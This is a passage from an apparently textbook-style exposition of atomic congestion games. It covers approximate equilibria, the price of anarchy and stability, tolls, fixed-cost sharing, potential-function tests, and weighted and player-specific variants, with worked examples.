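The players in each block thus nearly reach an equilibrium among themselves before the block's turn comes. With affine costs, their potential is then at most about twice its minimum. Moves that cut a player's cost by more than half can lower it only a little further, so the players make few such moves and barely affect those whose paths are already fixed. Caragiannis and colleagues also showed that the restriction on costs matters, because finding an approximate equilibrium is again PLS-complete if affine costs may have a negative constant term.

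Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi improved the factor by letting players respond to modified link costs during part of the algorithm. Their factors are still the best known:

| Highest power in the costs | Earlier factor | Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (affine) | 2 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 20 | 8.60 |
| 4 | 111 | 27.46 |
| 5 | 571 | 98.14 |

(In each case, the algorithm can get as close to the factor as one likes, but not quite reach it.)

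These guarantees are weak for traffic planning. With affine costs, a driver with a 60-minute trip could have an alternative route that takes 37 minutes. With the Bureau of Public Roads function, a polynomial of degree four, the alternative could take little more than two minutes. These are worst cases, and an actual result may be much better. A modeller can check any result by comparing each player's cost with the cost of their best response, which takes one shortest-path search per player.

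The worst cases may also be rare in practice. In *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games*, Giannakopoulos (2023) studied games whose link costs are subject to small random errors. He proved that if players move only when they can cut their cost by a factor of more than 1 + ε, they reach a (1 + ε)-approximate equilibrium in an expected number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε. The number also depends on how concentrated the errors are, and it grows as the errors get smaller. The result holds for any order of moves, and for networks where players have different endpoints. This suggests that the exponentially long sequences depend on finely tuned costs, which are unlikely to occur in travel times measured on real roads.

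## Judging an equilibrium by its total cost

An equilibrium can be a poor outcome for the players as a group. We can judge it by comparing its total cost C(s), the sum of all players' costs, with the optimum, the lowest total cost of any path choice profile. A game can have several equilibria, so game theorists use two ratios, both of which are at least 1. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the optimum, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium.

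Here are the ratios for four games from earlier sections, counting only pure equilibria:

| Game | Optimum | Best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players from S to T | 17 | 17 | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Rosenthal's six links | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Main road (10 or 14 minutes) and back road (15) | 25 | 28 | 28 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Two drivers with the free cross-link X–Y | 70 | 80 | 80 | 1.14 | 1.14 |

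In the last game, closing the cross-link would cut both drivers' trips from 40 minutes to 35, an effect known as Braess's paradox. But the optimum isn't always better for everyone. In the third game, both drivers need 14 minutes in equilibrium, while in the optimum one needs 10 minutes and the other 15.

Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues introduced the term "price of stability" in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*. They argue that it suits networks whose operator can suggest a path to every user, because the best equilibrium is the lowest-cost suggestion that no user acting alone would want to reject. The price of anarchy suits networks where nobody coordinates the travellers.

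### A bound from the potential

For many link costs, the Rosenthal potential stays fairly close to total cost. A link with affine cost a·k + b and x users contributes a·x² + b·x to total cost and a·x(x + 1)/2 + b·x to the potential. The second amount is never more than the first and never less than half of it, so C/2 ≤ Φ ≤ C in every profile. If s is a potential minimiser and s* is an optimal profile, then

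C(s) ≤ 2Φ(s) ≤ 2Φ(s*) ≤ 2C(s*).

With affine costs, the price of stability is therefore at most 2. For polynomials of degree d with nonnegative coefficients, the same argument gives a bound of d + 1, because 1^d + 2^d + ... + x^d is at least x^(d+1)/(d + 1). More generally, Anshelevich and colleagues show that if C ≤ A·Φ and Φ ≤ B·C in every profile, the price of stability is at most A·B.

Their proof starts from the optimum instead of using a potential minimiser, and lets the players make improvement steps until they reach an equilibrium. The potential falls at every step, so the chain of inequalities still holds at the end. Suppose a planner assigns everybody's path optimally on the first day but can't stop people from switching later. With affine costs, if people switch one at a time and only to lower their own costs, total cost never rises above twice the optimum.

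The potential can also give a better bound for a particular network. If link costs never fall with use, the optimal total cost is at least the lowest potential, since C(s*) ≥ Φ(s*) ≥ Φ(s). In the three-player network the lowest potential is 15, so the equilibrium with total cost 17 is at most about 13% above the optimum. A modeller can establish this without searching for the optimum.

With the Bureau of Public Roads function, the bound depends on how heavy the traffic is. The function has degree four, so the general factor is 5. But if no road carries more than its capacity u in the potential minimiser, each road's total cost is at most 1.15/1.03 times its share of the potential, and the equilibrium's total cost is within 12% of the optimum. If some roads carry up to twice their capacity, the factor is about 2.3.

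Anshelevich and colleagues also found stronger bounds for players who share an origin. With affine costs, the price of stability is then at most 4/3, the same bound as in the continuous-flow model. For any costs that rise with use, the best equilibrium costs no more than the optimum would if each player were replaced by two.

### How costly the worst equilibrium can be

As Roughgarden points out, the potential argument applies only to equilibria that minimize the potential. To bound the price of anarchy, we need an argument that works for every equilibrium.

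Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein (*The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*, 2005) and Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (*The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*) independently proved that the price of anarchy with affine costs is at most 5/2. The proof below follows Roughgarden (*Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, 2015). Let s be an equilibrium with loads x_e, and let s* be an optimal profile with loads y_e.

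1. Player i can't gain by switching alone to their path in the optimum. If they did switch, the load on each link of that path would be at most x_e + 1. Therefore C_i(s) ≤ sum of [a_e(x_e + 1) + b_e] over the links e in s*_i.
2. Add these inequalities for all players. Link e appears once for each of its y_e users in the optimum, so C(s) ≤ sum of y_e·[a_e(x_e + 1) + b_e] over all links.
3. For all nonnegative whole numbers x and y, y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x². Applying this to every link gives C(s) ≤ (5/3)C(s*) + (1/3)C(s).
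4. Subtract (1/3)C(s) from both sides and multiply by 3/2. The result is C(s) ≤ (5/2)C(s*).

Step 3 relies on the players being indivisible. When y = 1, the inequality is equivalent to (x − 1)(x − 2) ≥ 0, which is true for every whole number x but false for x = 1.5. When y is 2 or more, the right-hand side is always larger, and when y = 0 the inequality holds trivially.

The same inequality leads to a sharper bound on the best equilibrium. A potential minimiser satisfies both the inequality in step 2 and Φ(s) ≤ Φ(s*). Multiply the first by 1/√3, add the second, and compare the two sides link by link. This gives

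C(s) ≤ (1 + 1/√3)·C(s*),

or about 1.577 times the optimum. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*, showed that no smaller factor is possible and proved an upper bound of 1.6. Later work closed the small gap, as Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms*, report.

### A network that reaches 5/2

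Awerbuch and colleagues found a small network whose price of anarchy is exactly 5/2. It has three points, u, v and w, with a link in each direction between every two of them. The links uv, uw, vw and wv each cost their load, while vu and wu are free. Each of the four players can take a direct link or go through the third point:

| Player | Cost if all go direct | Two-link path | Cost if all take two links | Cost after then switching alone to the direct link |
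|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from u to v | 1 | u–w–v | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| 2, from u to w | 1 | u–v–w | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| 3, from v to w | 1 | v–u–w | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |
| 4, from w to v | 1 | w–u–v | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |

The direct paths form an equilibrium with a total cost of 4, which is optimal. The two-link paths also form an equilibrium, because no player can lower their cost by switching alone, but their total cost is 10. The price of anarchy is therefore 10/4 = 5/2, and the price of stability is 1.

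Dividing an equilibrium's total cost by its potential gives a valid bound on how far it is from the optimum only if the equilibrium minimises the potential. The potential is 4 when all the players go direct and 8 when they all take two links, so the test is not valid for the second equilibrium. A modeller who computed only that equilibrium might still apply the test and conclude that its total cost was within 25% of the optimum.

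### Steeper costs

For polynomial costs of degree d, we can replace the inequality in step 3 with

y(x + 1)^d ≤ λ·y^(d+1) + μ·x^(d+1),

where λ and μ are numbers that make it true for all nonnegative whole numbers x and y, with μ below 1. The price of anarchy is then at most λ/(1 − μ). Roughgarden proved that the best choice of λ and μ always gives the exact worst case for congestion games. The results grow very quickly:

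| Highest power in the costs | Bound on the best equilibrium from the potential | Worst-case price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (affine) | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 41.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 268 |

As d increases, the price of stability grows in proportion to d. The price of anarchy grows much faster, roughly like a multiple of d/ln d raised to the power d + 1. So when link costs are steep, the total cost can depend heavily on which equilibrium the players reach. Neither bound depends on the number of players or the size of the network.

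The gap between the best and worst equilibria is much smaller if players can have different sizes. *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* (2018) proves that when link costs are polynomials of degree at most d, the ratio of even the best equilibrium's total cost to the minimum possible can grow like (c·d/ln d)^(d + 1) for some constant c, as it can for the worst equilibrium.

The bounds on the price of anarchy do not require players to reach a pure equilibrium. The proof only uses the fact that no player would gain by switching to one particular path, which is the same whatever the others are doing. Roughgarden showed that the same bounds therefore hold for the expected total cost of mixed equilibria. They also hold for the average total cost of repeated play if, in the long run, no player would have done better by taking the same path every day. The two drivers who switch roads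 simultaneously every day don't meet this condition, because each always needs 20 minutes but would have averaged 15 by staying on one road.

### Would players stay in a worst-case equilibrium?

In the four-player network, no player in the bad equilibrium would change their own cost by switching alone to the direct link. In September 2026, Colton Hill, Brandon Collins and Philip Brown proved a general result that explains this in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*. For link costs built from a given set of nonnegative, nondecreasing and convex functions, every player in a game that attains the worst-case price of anarchy is indifferent between their equilibrium path and their path in the optimum.

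Such an equilibrium can easily break down. Suppose player 1 switches to the direct link, which leaves their cost unchanged. Player 2 can now cut their cost from 4 to 2 by doing the same. Players 3 and 4 can then each reduce their cost by 1, and everybody ends up on a direct link. Hill and colleagues suggest that worst-case equilibria will be rare, because they require finely tuned costs, and that players could avoid them by randomising among equally good paths.

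They also measured how strongly players prefer an equilibrium to the optimum. For each player, take the extra cost of switching alone to their optimal path, and divide the sum of these extra costs by the equilibrium's total cost. Call the result S. With affine costs, the proof above then gives a bound of

(5/3)/(2/3 + S).

The bound is 5/2 when S is 0 and about 1.43 when S is 0.5. Hill and colleagues compute tighter bounds for some values of S with a linear programme, which also covers games with tolls.

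Players can strictly prefer to stay in a very inefficient equilibrium. In the four-player network, suppose a third user would raise the cost of uv or uw to 3.1 instead of 3, and a second user would raise the cost of vw or wv to 2.1 instead of 2. Every player would then strictly prefer to stay on their two-link path, and the total cost would still be 10 instead of 4. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because these costs are no longer affine and the worst case for the larger class is above 5/2. Players have to be indifferent only in the worst case, so the theorem is little reassurance about an equilibrium that costs twice the optimum.

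### Tolls that turn the potential into total cost

A planner can change the equilibria by charging for the use of links. We want the potential of the game with tolls to equal the total cost of travel, so that an optimal profile minimises it. On each link, the cost with the toll, ĉ(k), must therefore satisfy

ĉ(1) + ĉ(2) + ... + ĉ(x) = x·c(x)

for every load x. Subtracting the equation for k − 1 from the equation for k gives ĉ(k) = k·c(k) − (k − 1)·c(k − 1). The toll is the difference between this and the ordinary cost c(k):

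toll(k) = (k − 1)·(c(k) − c(k − 1)).

When k users share a link, each pays a toll equal to the extra cost that one user imposes on the other k − 1. A lone user pays no toll. If the link's cost falls as more users join, the toll is negative, so it is a subsidy.

With these tolls, the potential is the total cost of travel, not counting the tolls themselves. An optimal profile is therefore an equilibrium, and every improvement step lowers the total cost of travel. For example, the toll for two users of the main road above is worth 4 minutes, so each driver's cost there, including the toll, is 18 minutes. One of them does better by taking the back road, and the total falls from 28 minutes to the optimal 25. Nobody pays a toll in the new equilibrium.

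Setting the toll on a link requires only that link's costs and current load, but the derivation fails if drivers differ in how they weigh money against time.

Even when tolls do work, bad equilibria can remain, because total cost can be above its minimum even when no single player can reduce it by switching paths. In Rosenthal's six-link example, the equilibrium with total cost 3 remains an equilibrium under the tolls. Either player could leave it only by joining the other on a link, which would raise total cost to 8 or 9. The bad equilibrium of the four-player network also remains. With the toll, each costly link costs 2k − 1, so player 1 pays 4 on the two-link path and would pay 5 on the direct link. Player 1 was indifferent between the two without the toll, but now strictly prefers the two-link path.

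Tolls can even create an equilibrium that is worse than any possible without them. Suppose each of three players has a short route made of two links, M and N, with costs 2k and k. Instead of their own route, players can take this detour:

| Player | Own route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1, N1 | M2, N2, M3 |
| 2 | M2, N2 | M3, N3, M1 |
| 3 | M3, N3 | M1, N1, M2 |

If the players all take their own routes, each has a cost of 3, for an optimal total of 9. If they all take their detours, each M link has two users and each N link has one, so each player has a cost of 4 + 1 + 4 = 9, for a total of 27. Without tolls, this is not an equilibrium, because a player who switched back alone would have a cost of 8. With tolls, it is an equilibrium, because the detour costs 6 + 1 + 6 = 13 and switching back costs 10 + 3 = 13. Its total cost, excluding tolls, is 3 times the optimum, above the limit of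 5/2 for affine costs without tolls. A planner who uses these tolls should therefore also guide players towards the optimum, for instance by suggesting routes.

Other interventions delay drivers instead of charging them, and those delays are real costs. Christodoulou and colleagues count them when they study changes to link costs based on a forecast of demand. For link costs that are polynomials of degree d, they choose a number β between 1 and d + 1 to express their confidence in the forecast. The modified game always has an equilibrium that costs at most β(d + 1) times the original optimum, and at most (d + 1)/β times if the forecast is right. With affine costs and β = 2, the best equilibrium is optimal if the forecast is right and costs at most four times the optimum if it is wrong. They also prove that no such scheme can make every equilibrium optimal under a correct forecast without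 risking unlimited losses under a wrong one.

### Sharing a fixed cost

When players share a fixed cost, an extra user benefits the others instead of slowing them down. Suppose a link costs F to build and its k users each pay F/k. If x players use the link, it contributes only F to the total cost, but its contribution to the potential is F·H(x), where

H(x) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/x.

The potential therefore lies between the total cost and H(n) times the total cost, where n is the number of players. Anshelevich and colleagues conclude that the price of stability is at most H(n). H(n) grows slowly, from about 5.2 for 100 players to 14.4 for a million.

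The bound is the best possible for networks with one-way links. Suppose four households can share a cable that costs €121, or build private connections that cost €120, €60, €40 and €30 respectively. If all four share, each pays €30.25, so the fourth household builds its own connection for €30. The others would now pay €40.33 each, so the third leaves to save 33 cents. The second then leaves because €60 is less than €60.50, and the first because €120 is less than €121. In this outcome, which is the only equilibrium, the households pay €250 in total. That is about 2.07 times the optimum, just below the four-player bound, H(4), of about 2.08.

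The worst equilibrium can cost much more than the optimum. If n players can use a link that costs 1 or a link that costs n, and those on the same link split its cost equally, they may all be on the expensive one and pay 1 each. A player who switched alone would also pay 1, so nobody has a reason to move, and the total cost is n times the optimum.

The bound H(n) still holds if the cost of building a link rises with the number of users, as long as each extra user adds no more than the one before. If users also suffer delays that are polynomials of degree d, the bound becomes (d + 1)·H(n).

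The tolls from the previous section also work here in principle, but they are subsidies that cover a link's whole cost as soon as two people use it. The four households would choose to share the cable, but somebody else would have to pay the €121.

### When the optimum is hard to find

To calculate either ratio exactly, a modeller needs to know the optimum. Meyers and Schulz (2008), in *The Complexity of Welfare Maximization in Congestion Games*, worked out how hard it is to find in network congestion games with nonnegative costs. The answer depends on the players' endpoints and on how the cost per user changes with the load:

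| Cost per user | Common endpoints | Common origin only | Different endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never falls | NP-hard | NP-hard | Not even approximable |
| Never falls, and each extra user adds at least as much to total cost as the last | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Not even approximable |
| Never rises | Polynomial time | Not even approximable | Not even approximable |
| Never rises, and each extra user adds no more to total cost than the last | Polynomial time | NP-hard | NP-hard |
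| May rise and fall | Not even approximable | Not even approximable | Not even approximable |

"Not even approximable" means that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a total cost within any fixed factor of the optimum. When players have different endpoints, the proof again uses links that have zero cost unless players share them. A method with any such guarantee could decide whether the optimum is zero, which is NP-hard.

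The second row covers the affine and polynomial costs that most models use. If all players share an origin, the modeller can adapt the minimum-cost flow method from the previous section by giving the k-th copy of each link the cost k·c(k) − (k − 1)·c(k − 1). This equals the link's cost plus its toll, so the method minimises total cost for the same reason that the tolls make the optimum an equilibrium.

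If all players have the same start and destination and link costs never rise with use, the optimum is even easier to find. Moving everyone onto the path of the player with the lowest cost never raises total cost, so the modeller can set every link's cost to c(n) and find the shortest path. Sending everyone along that path is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched to another path would face at least as high a cost. The price of stability is therefore 1.

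The first row includes costs that jump once and then level off, such as 0 for one user and 1 each for two or more. When all players share the same endpoints, finding the optimum for such costs is NP-hard, but the flow method still finds an equilibrium quickly. Meyers and Schulz suggest using this equilibrium to approximate the optimum. If nothing else is known about the costs, the guarantee is weak, because the equilibrium could cost up to n times the optimum. This bound holds because a link's potential includes its current cost per user at least once, so total cost is at most n times the potential. For a particular network, dividing the equilibrium's total cost by its potential may give a much better bound.

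## Checking whether a changed model still has a potential

Real routing problems often break one of the four modelling conditions. For example, lorries may share the road with cars, a taxi firm may control several vehicles, or residents may pay a lower toll. Rosenthal's theorem then does not apply directly, but the changed game may still have a potential. Some games also have a pure equilibrium without a potential. Monderer and Shapley found a test for an exact potential that uses only the players' costs.

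### The four-step test

The test uses two players who each switch between two paths while everyone else stays put. Player 1 switches, then player 2 switches, then player 1 switches back, then player 2 switches back. Each step changes the mover's own cost by some amount, possibly zero. The game has an exact potential if and only if these four changes add up to zero for every pair of players, every two paths for each of them, and every choice of paths by the others.

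If the game has an exact potential, the sum must be zero, because the potential changes by the mover's cost change at each step and returns to its starting value. Conversely, suppose every such sum is zero. Then two consecutive moves by different players add up to the same change in either order. We can therefore rearrange any sequence of moves to put all of player 1's moves first, then player 2's, and so on, without affecting the total. This means the total depends only on the first and last profiles, so adding up cost changes from a fixed starting profile, as we did for the six-link example, gives each profile a single potential value.

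In Rosenthal's six-link example, the four changes in the movers' costs are −3, +4, −3 and +2, which add up to zero. In matching pennies, the players can move through the four cells in a cycle, with each mover turning a loss of $1 into a gain of $1. Each of the four moves changes the mover's cost by −2, so the changes add up to −8 and the game has no exact potential.

For routing games, we can do most of the test link by link. A link affects the sum only if each player uses it on exactly one of their two paths. It then contributes the difference between what player 1 adds to player 2's cost there and what player 2 adds to player 1's. A game therefore passes the test if any two players who share a link always add equal amounts to each other's costs there. In Rosenthal's model they do, because each player's cost on the link starts at the same amount and changes to the same new amount when the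 other arrives.

A game that fails the test may still have a weaker kind of potential. A weighted potential changes by the mover's cost change times a positive number that is fixed for each player. A game has one if it passes the test after each player's costs are multiplied by such a number. An even weaker kind of potential only has to fall at every improvement step. One exists whenever improvement steps can't go on forever, because the number of other profiles that players can still reach by improvement steps then falls with each step.

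### Every exact potential game is a congestion game

Monderer and Shapley also proved a converse of Rosenthal's result. Every finite game with an exact potential is isomorphic to a congestion game, which means the two games have the same costs once we match up their players and strategies.

To see why, note that C_i(s) − Φ(s) doesn't change when player i moves, since both terms change by the same amount. The difference therefore depends only on the other players' choices. We can reproduce the two parts of each player's cost with two kinds of shared resource:

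- For every profile, create a resource that costs each user that profile's potential if all players use it, and nothing otherwise. A strategy includes the resources of all profiles in which it appears. Only the profile actually played has a resource that everybody uses, so each player pays Φ(s).
- For every player i and every combination of choices by the others, create a resource that player i always uses. Each other player uses it unless they make their choice in that combination. Player i is alone on it only when the others play exactly that combination, and then pays C_i(s) − Φ(s). With two or more users it costs nothing.

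In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, confessing always gains a suspect one year of freedom, from six to seven if the other suspect stays silent and from none to one if the other confesses. If we count years of freedom as negative costs, minus the number of confessions is an exact potential. Subtracting this potential from a suspect's cost leaves −6 if the other suspect stays silent and +1 if the other confesses. The construction turns the dilemma into a congestion game with eight resources.

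The resources in a strategy need not form a path, so the result need not be a road network. Milchtaich's *Representation of Finite Games as Network Congestion Games* (2013) proves that a network version always exists if some links are open to only one player. It represents each shared resource as a public link and connects these links with private ones that cost nothing. The network may look nothing like the original problem. For example, the three-player game from S to T has five links, but this method would give it 54 public links and many private ones.

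### A dispatcher with two vehicles

Rosenthal ended his *Networks* paper with a game in which one player controls two vehicles. Player 1 sends one vehicle from A to B. Player 2, a dispatcher, sends two vehicles from A to C and wants to minimise their combined cost. The costs per vehicle are:

| Link | From | To | 1 vehicle | 2 vehicles | 3 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | 5 | 7 | 9 |
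| 2 | A | C | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | B | C | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every vehicle starts on link 1 or link 2. This table gives player 1's cost and then the dispatcher's:

| | Dispatcher: both on link 1 | Dispatcher: one on each | Dispatcher: both on link 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 on link 1 | 9, 34 | 7, 11 | 5, 12 |
| Player 1 on link 2 | 0, 30 | 6, 15 | 7, 14 |

For example, if all three vehicles start on link 1, each incurs a cost of 9 there. The dispatcher's two vehicles each incur a further cost of 8 on link 3, so the dispatcher's total cost is 34.

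Suppose all three start on link 2, with costs (7, 14). The players can then go round in a cycle:

1. Player 1 moves to link 1 and cuts their cost from 7 to 5.
2. The dispatcher moves one vehicle to link 1 and cuts the pair's cost from 12 to 11.
3. Player 1 moves back to link 2 and cuts their cost from 7 to 6.
4. The dispatcher moves the vehicle back to link 2 and cuts the pair's cost from 15 to 14.

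The changes add up to −5, so the game has no exact potential. Every step in the cycle is an improvement, so no other function can fall at every improvement step either. The two profiles outside the cycle are not equilibria. If all three vehicles start on link 1, player 1 can cut their cost from 9 to 0, and the dispatcher can then cut theirs from 30 to 14. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium.

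If two independent drivers replaced the dispatcher, the game would have a pure equilibrium. Player 1 would take link 1 at a cost of 5, and the two drivers would take link 2 at a cost of 6 each. A driver who switched to link 1 would face a cost of 7 + 4 = 11. The dispatcher makes this switch because it raises one vehicle's cost by 5 but lowers the other's by 6.

This example depends on the costs on link 2 not lying on a straight line. If every link had an affine cost a·k + b, two players with f and g vehicles on a link would each add a·f·g to the other's total cost. These amounts are equal, so the game would have an exact potential and a pure equilibrium.

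### Splitting flow over several paths

A haulage firm with a very large fleet can split its flow over several paths in almost any proportion. Each possible split is then a pure strategy, and the firm's cost on a link is f times c(x), where f is its own flow on the link and x is the total flow there. The firm still takes into account how its choices affect its own vehicles, unlike travellers in the continuous-flow model, who are each too small to affect link costs.

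For smooth costs, the four-step test becomes a condition on derivatives. When another player slightly increases their flow on a link, the firm's marginal cost there rises at the rate

c'(x) + f·c''(x).

An exact potential requires this rate to be the same for any two players on the link. If their flows differ, the rates are equal only where c'' is zero, so in general only affine costs guarantee an exact potential. The condition is also restrictive outside traffic. In *Potential Games*, Yildiz (2024) applies it to firms that set prices and finds that a potential exists only if demand is linear and symmetric.

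A pure equilibrium still exists if link costs are continuous, nondecreasing and convex, as the Bureau of Public Roads function is. Each firm's cost is then convex in its own flow, so a fixed-point argument similar to Nash's applies, with shares of flow in place of probabilities.

The argument does not work for whole vehicles. *On the Complexity of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Congestion and Local-Effect Games* proves that it is strongly NP-hard to decide whether a network game with players of different sizes has a pure equilibrium. This holds whether or not players may split their flow.

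### Players of unequal weight

Suppose each player takes one path, but player i adds a weight w_i to the load on each link of that path, and the cost to each user depends on the total weight. The arrival argument failed for a car of weight 1 and a lorry of weight 2 on a link whose cost equals its load, because the sum of their costs on arrival depended on who arrived first.

Multiplying each player's cost by their weight makes the sum the same in either order. It is 1·1 + 2·3 = 7 if the car arrives first and 2·2 + 1·3 = 7 if the lorry does.

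The same method works for any affine cost a·x + b. Player i adds a·w_i to player j's cost, which becomes a·w_i·w_j after we multiply by player j's weight. Player j adds the same amount to player i's multiplied cost. A link with total weight x therefore contributes

(a/2)·(x² + the sum of its users' squared weights) + b·x

to a weighted potential. When player i switches paths, the potential changes by w_i times the change in their cost, so its minimiser is a pure equilibrium.

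A weighted potential also exists for exponential costs, but with different multipliers. If a link with load x costs 2^x, the multiplier for player i's cost is 1 − 2^(−w_i), which is 1/2 for the car and 3/4 for the lorry. A player who arrives when the load is y contributes 2^(y + w_i) − 2^y. These terms telescope, so they sum to 2^x − 1 whatever order the players arrive in, which is 7 for the car and the lorry together. All links must have the same base, because the multipliers depend on it.

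Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2011), in *Characterizing the Existence of Potential Functions in Weighted Congestion Games*, proved that continuous costs guarantee a weighted potential only if they are all affine or all exponential with the same base. In the exponential case, each link can have its own scaling factor and added constant.

Harks and Klimm (2012), in *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, showed that the costs that guarantee a weighted potential are also the only continuous ones that guarantee a pure equilibrium. For any other continuous costs, there is a counterexample with three players, which can be built on a directed road network if the costs are positive. A model with cars, lorries and Bureau of Public Roads costs therefore has no general guarantee of a pure equilibrium.

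Their example with cubic costs has six resources, each of which costs x³ at load x. Player 1 has weight 1 and player 2 has weight 2. Player 3 has weight 1 and always uses resources 3 and 4. The table gives the costs to players 1 and 2 before multiplying by weight:

| | Player 2 uses 1, 2 and 4 | Player 2 uses 3, 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 uses 1, 2 and 3 | 62, 81 | 66, 80 |
| Player 1 uses 4, 5 and 6 | 66, 80 | 62, 81 |

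Player 1 prefers the diagonal, where the costs are (62, 81), and player 2 prefers to be off it, as in matching pennies, because sharing affects them differently. On the diagonal, players 1 and 2 share two resources that player 3 doesn't use. Off the diagonal, they share one resource with player 3, and its load of 4 gives it a very high cost.

A weaker condition is enough when there are only two players. Harks and Klimm proved that a two-player game always has a pure equilibrium if costs are monotonic and every non-constant cost function is a multiple of every other, plus a constant. Bureau of Public Roads functions meet this condition, since they all have the form a·x⁴ + b. So do functions of the form F/x, which divide a fixed cost F among players in proportion to their weights. With three or more players of unequal weight, neither type of cost guarantees a pure equilibrium.

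These results concern guarantees for every possible network and set of weights, so a particular game with other costs may still have a potential. Harks and colleagues give an example with three players of weights 1, 2 and 5:

| Load | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The cost falls between loads 3 and 5, but every game with these weights and costs passes the test after we multiply each player's cost by their weight.

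A limited guarantee remains for some other costs. According to *Approximate pure nash equilibria in weighted congestion games*, games with quadratic costs always have a profile in which no player can cut their cost by more than a factor of 4/3. For concave costs, the factor is 3/2.

The weighted potential for affine costs assumes that a player has the same weight on every link. Suppose a lorry delays others as much as four cars on a hill but only as much as two on a flat road. To equalise the effects that the lorry and a car have on each other, the lorry's multiplier must be four times the car's on the hill but twice the car's on the flat road. No single multiplier works for both, so such a game generally has no weighted potential.

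### Players with their own link costs

The same traffic may also affect drivers differently. If sharing a road delays Ann by two minutes and Ben by five, they add unequal amounts to each other's travel times, and the game can fail the four-step test.

In the model of Milchtaich (1996), *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, all players have the same weight, but each has their own cost function for every link. Milchtaich proved that a pure equilibrium exists if each player chooses a single link and no player's cost falls as that link gets more users.

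His proof adds players one at a time. Each newcomer takes their best link, which may make someone already on it want to leave. That player moves to their own best link, where somebody else may then want to leave, and so on. After each move, the link just joined has one more user than before the newcomer arrived, and every other link has the same number as before. Each mover therefore chose their link when it was at its fullest and all others were at their emptiest, so they have no reason to move again. The chain ends after at most one move per player, so the procedure takes at most n(n + 1)/2 steps.

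The game need not have the finite improvement property, however. Milchtaich gives an example with three drivers and three links. With his payoffs rescaled as costs, each driver has two usable links:

| Driver | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unusable | 3 alone, 6 shared | 1 alone, 7 shared |
| 2 | 1 alone, 7 shared | Unusable | 3 alone, 6 shared |
| 3 | 3 alone, 6 shared | 1 alone, 7 shared | Unusable |

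Driver 1 starts on link 2 and the others start on link 1. Driver 1 moves to the empty link 3, which cuts their cost from 3 to 1. Driver 2 joins driver 1 on link 3 to cut their own cost from 7 to 6. Driver 3, now alone on link 1, moves to the empty link 2 and goes from 3 to 1. Driver 1 then joins driver 3 on link 2, driver 2 moves to the empty link 1, and driver 3 joins driver 2. Every move was the mover's best response, but the drivers are back where they began.

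The cycle lasts only if the drivers move in this order. If driver 2 moves first, for example, driver 2 takes link 3 at a cost of 3, and all three drivers are in equilibrium. Milchtaich proved that there is always some sequence of best responses that leads to an equilibrium, so players who move one at a time in a random order will reach one with probability 1.

A pure equilibrium is no longer guaranteed if players also have different weights. Milchtaich constructed a game with three links and players of weights 1, 2 and 3 that has none. If all players have the same cost functions, each player chooses a single link and costs are nondecreasing, a pure equilibrium exists even with unequal weights, for a reason that also applies to the worst-link games below.

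Equilibria can also disappear when players choose paths through a network. Suppose two drivers each have two routes, and each route of one driver shares exactly one stretch of road with each route of the other. If only driver 1 minds sharing on two of the four stretches, and only driver 2 minds on the other two, the game can be matching pennies. Milchtaich's 2013 paper generalises this by showing that every finite game is isomorphic to a network game in which players have their own cost functions, and also to one in which they have different weights. No theorem can therefore guarantee an equilibrium for every game in either class.

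Junctions can create the same problem even if all drivers have the same preferences. If the four stretches are junctions where one driver gives way to the other, each junction delays only the driver who gives way.

### Personal charges on top of a common cost

Differences between players do no harm if they don't depend on traffic. Suppose player i's cost on link e is c_e(x_e) + t_ie, where t_ie is a fixed personal charge. Sharing the link still adds the same amount to both players' costs, because the charges don't change. The function

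Φ(s) + the sum of all charges that players incur on their chosen paths

is an exact potential. A toll discount for residents therefore leaves the existence of a pure equilibrium intact, even though it gives residents and visitors different costs.

Fixed tolls also preserve the potential when drivers value time differently. Suppose a bridge has a toll of €2, and a minute is worth 20 cents to Ann and 50 cents to Ben. The toll is then equivalent to 10 minutes for Ann and 4 minutes for Ben. Each driver's toll in minutes is a fixed personal charge added to a travel time common to all drivers, so the game has an exact potential in minutes and a weighted potential in euros.

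This method fails if the toll rises with traffic. A €1 increase would be equivalent to 5 extra minutes for Ann but only 2 for Ben, so they would no longer add equal amounts to each other's costs. When drivers value time differently, the load-dependent tolls that make the potential equal total travel cost can therefore leave the game without a potential.

### When only the worst link counts

A game in which each player's cost is the highest link cost on their path, instead of the sum, can fail the four-step test. If a shared link costs 1 with one user and 4 with two, and Ann's path also includes a link that costs 5, her cost is 5 whether or not Ben uses the shared link. Ben uses only the shared link, so his cost rises by 3 when Ann uses it too.

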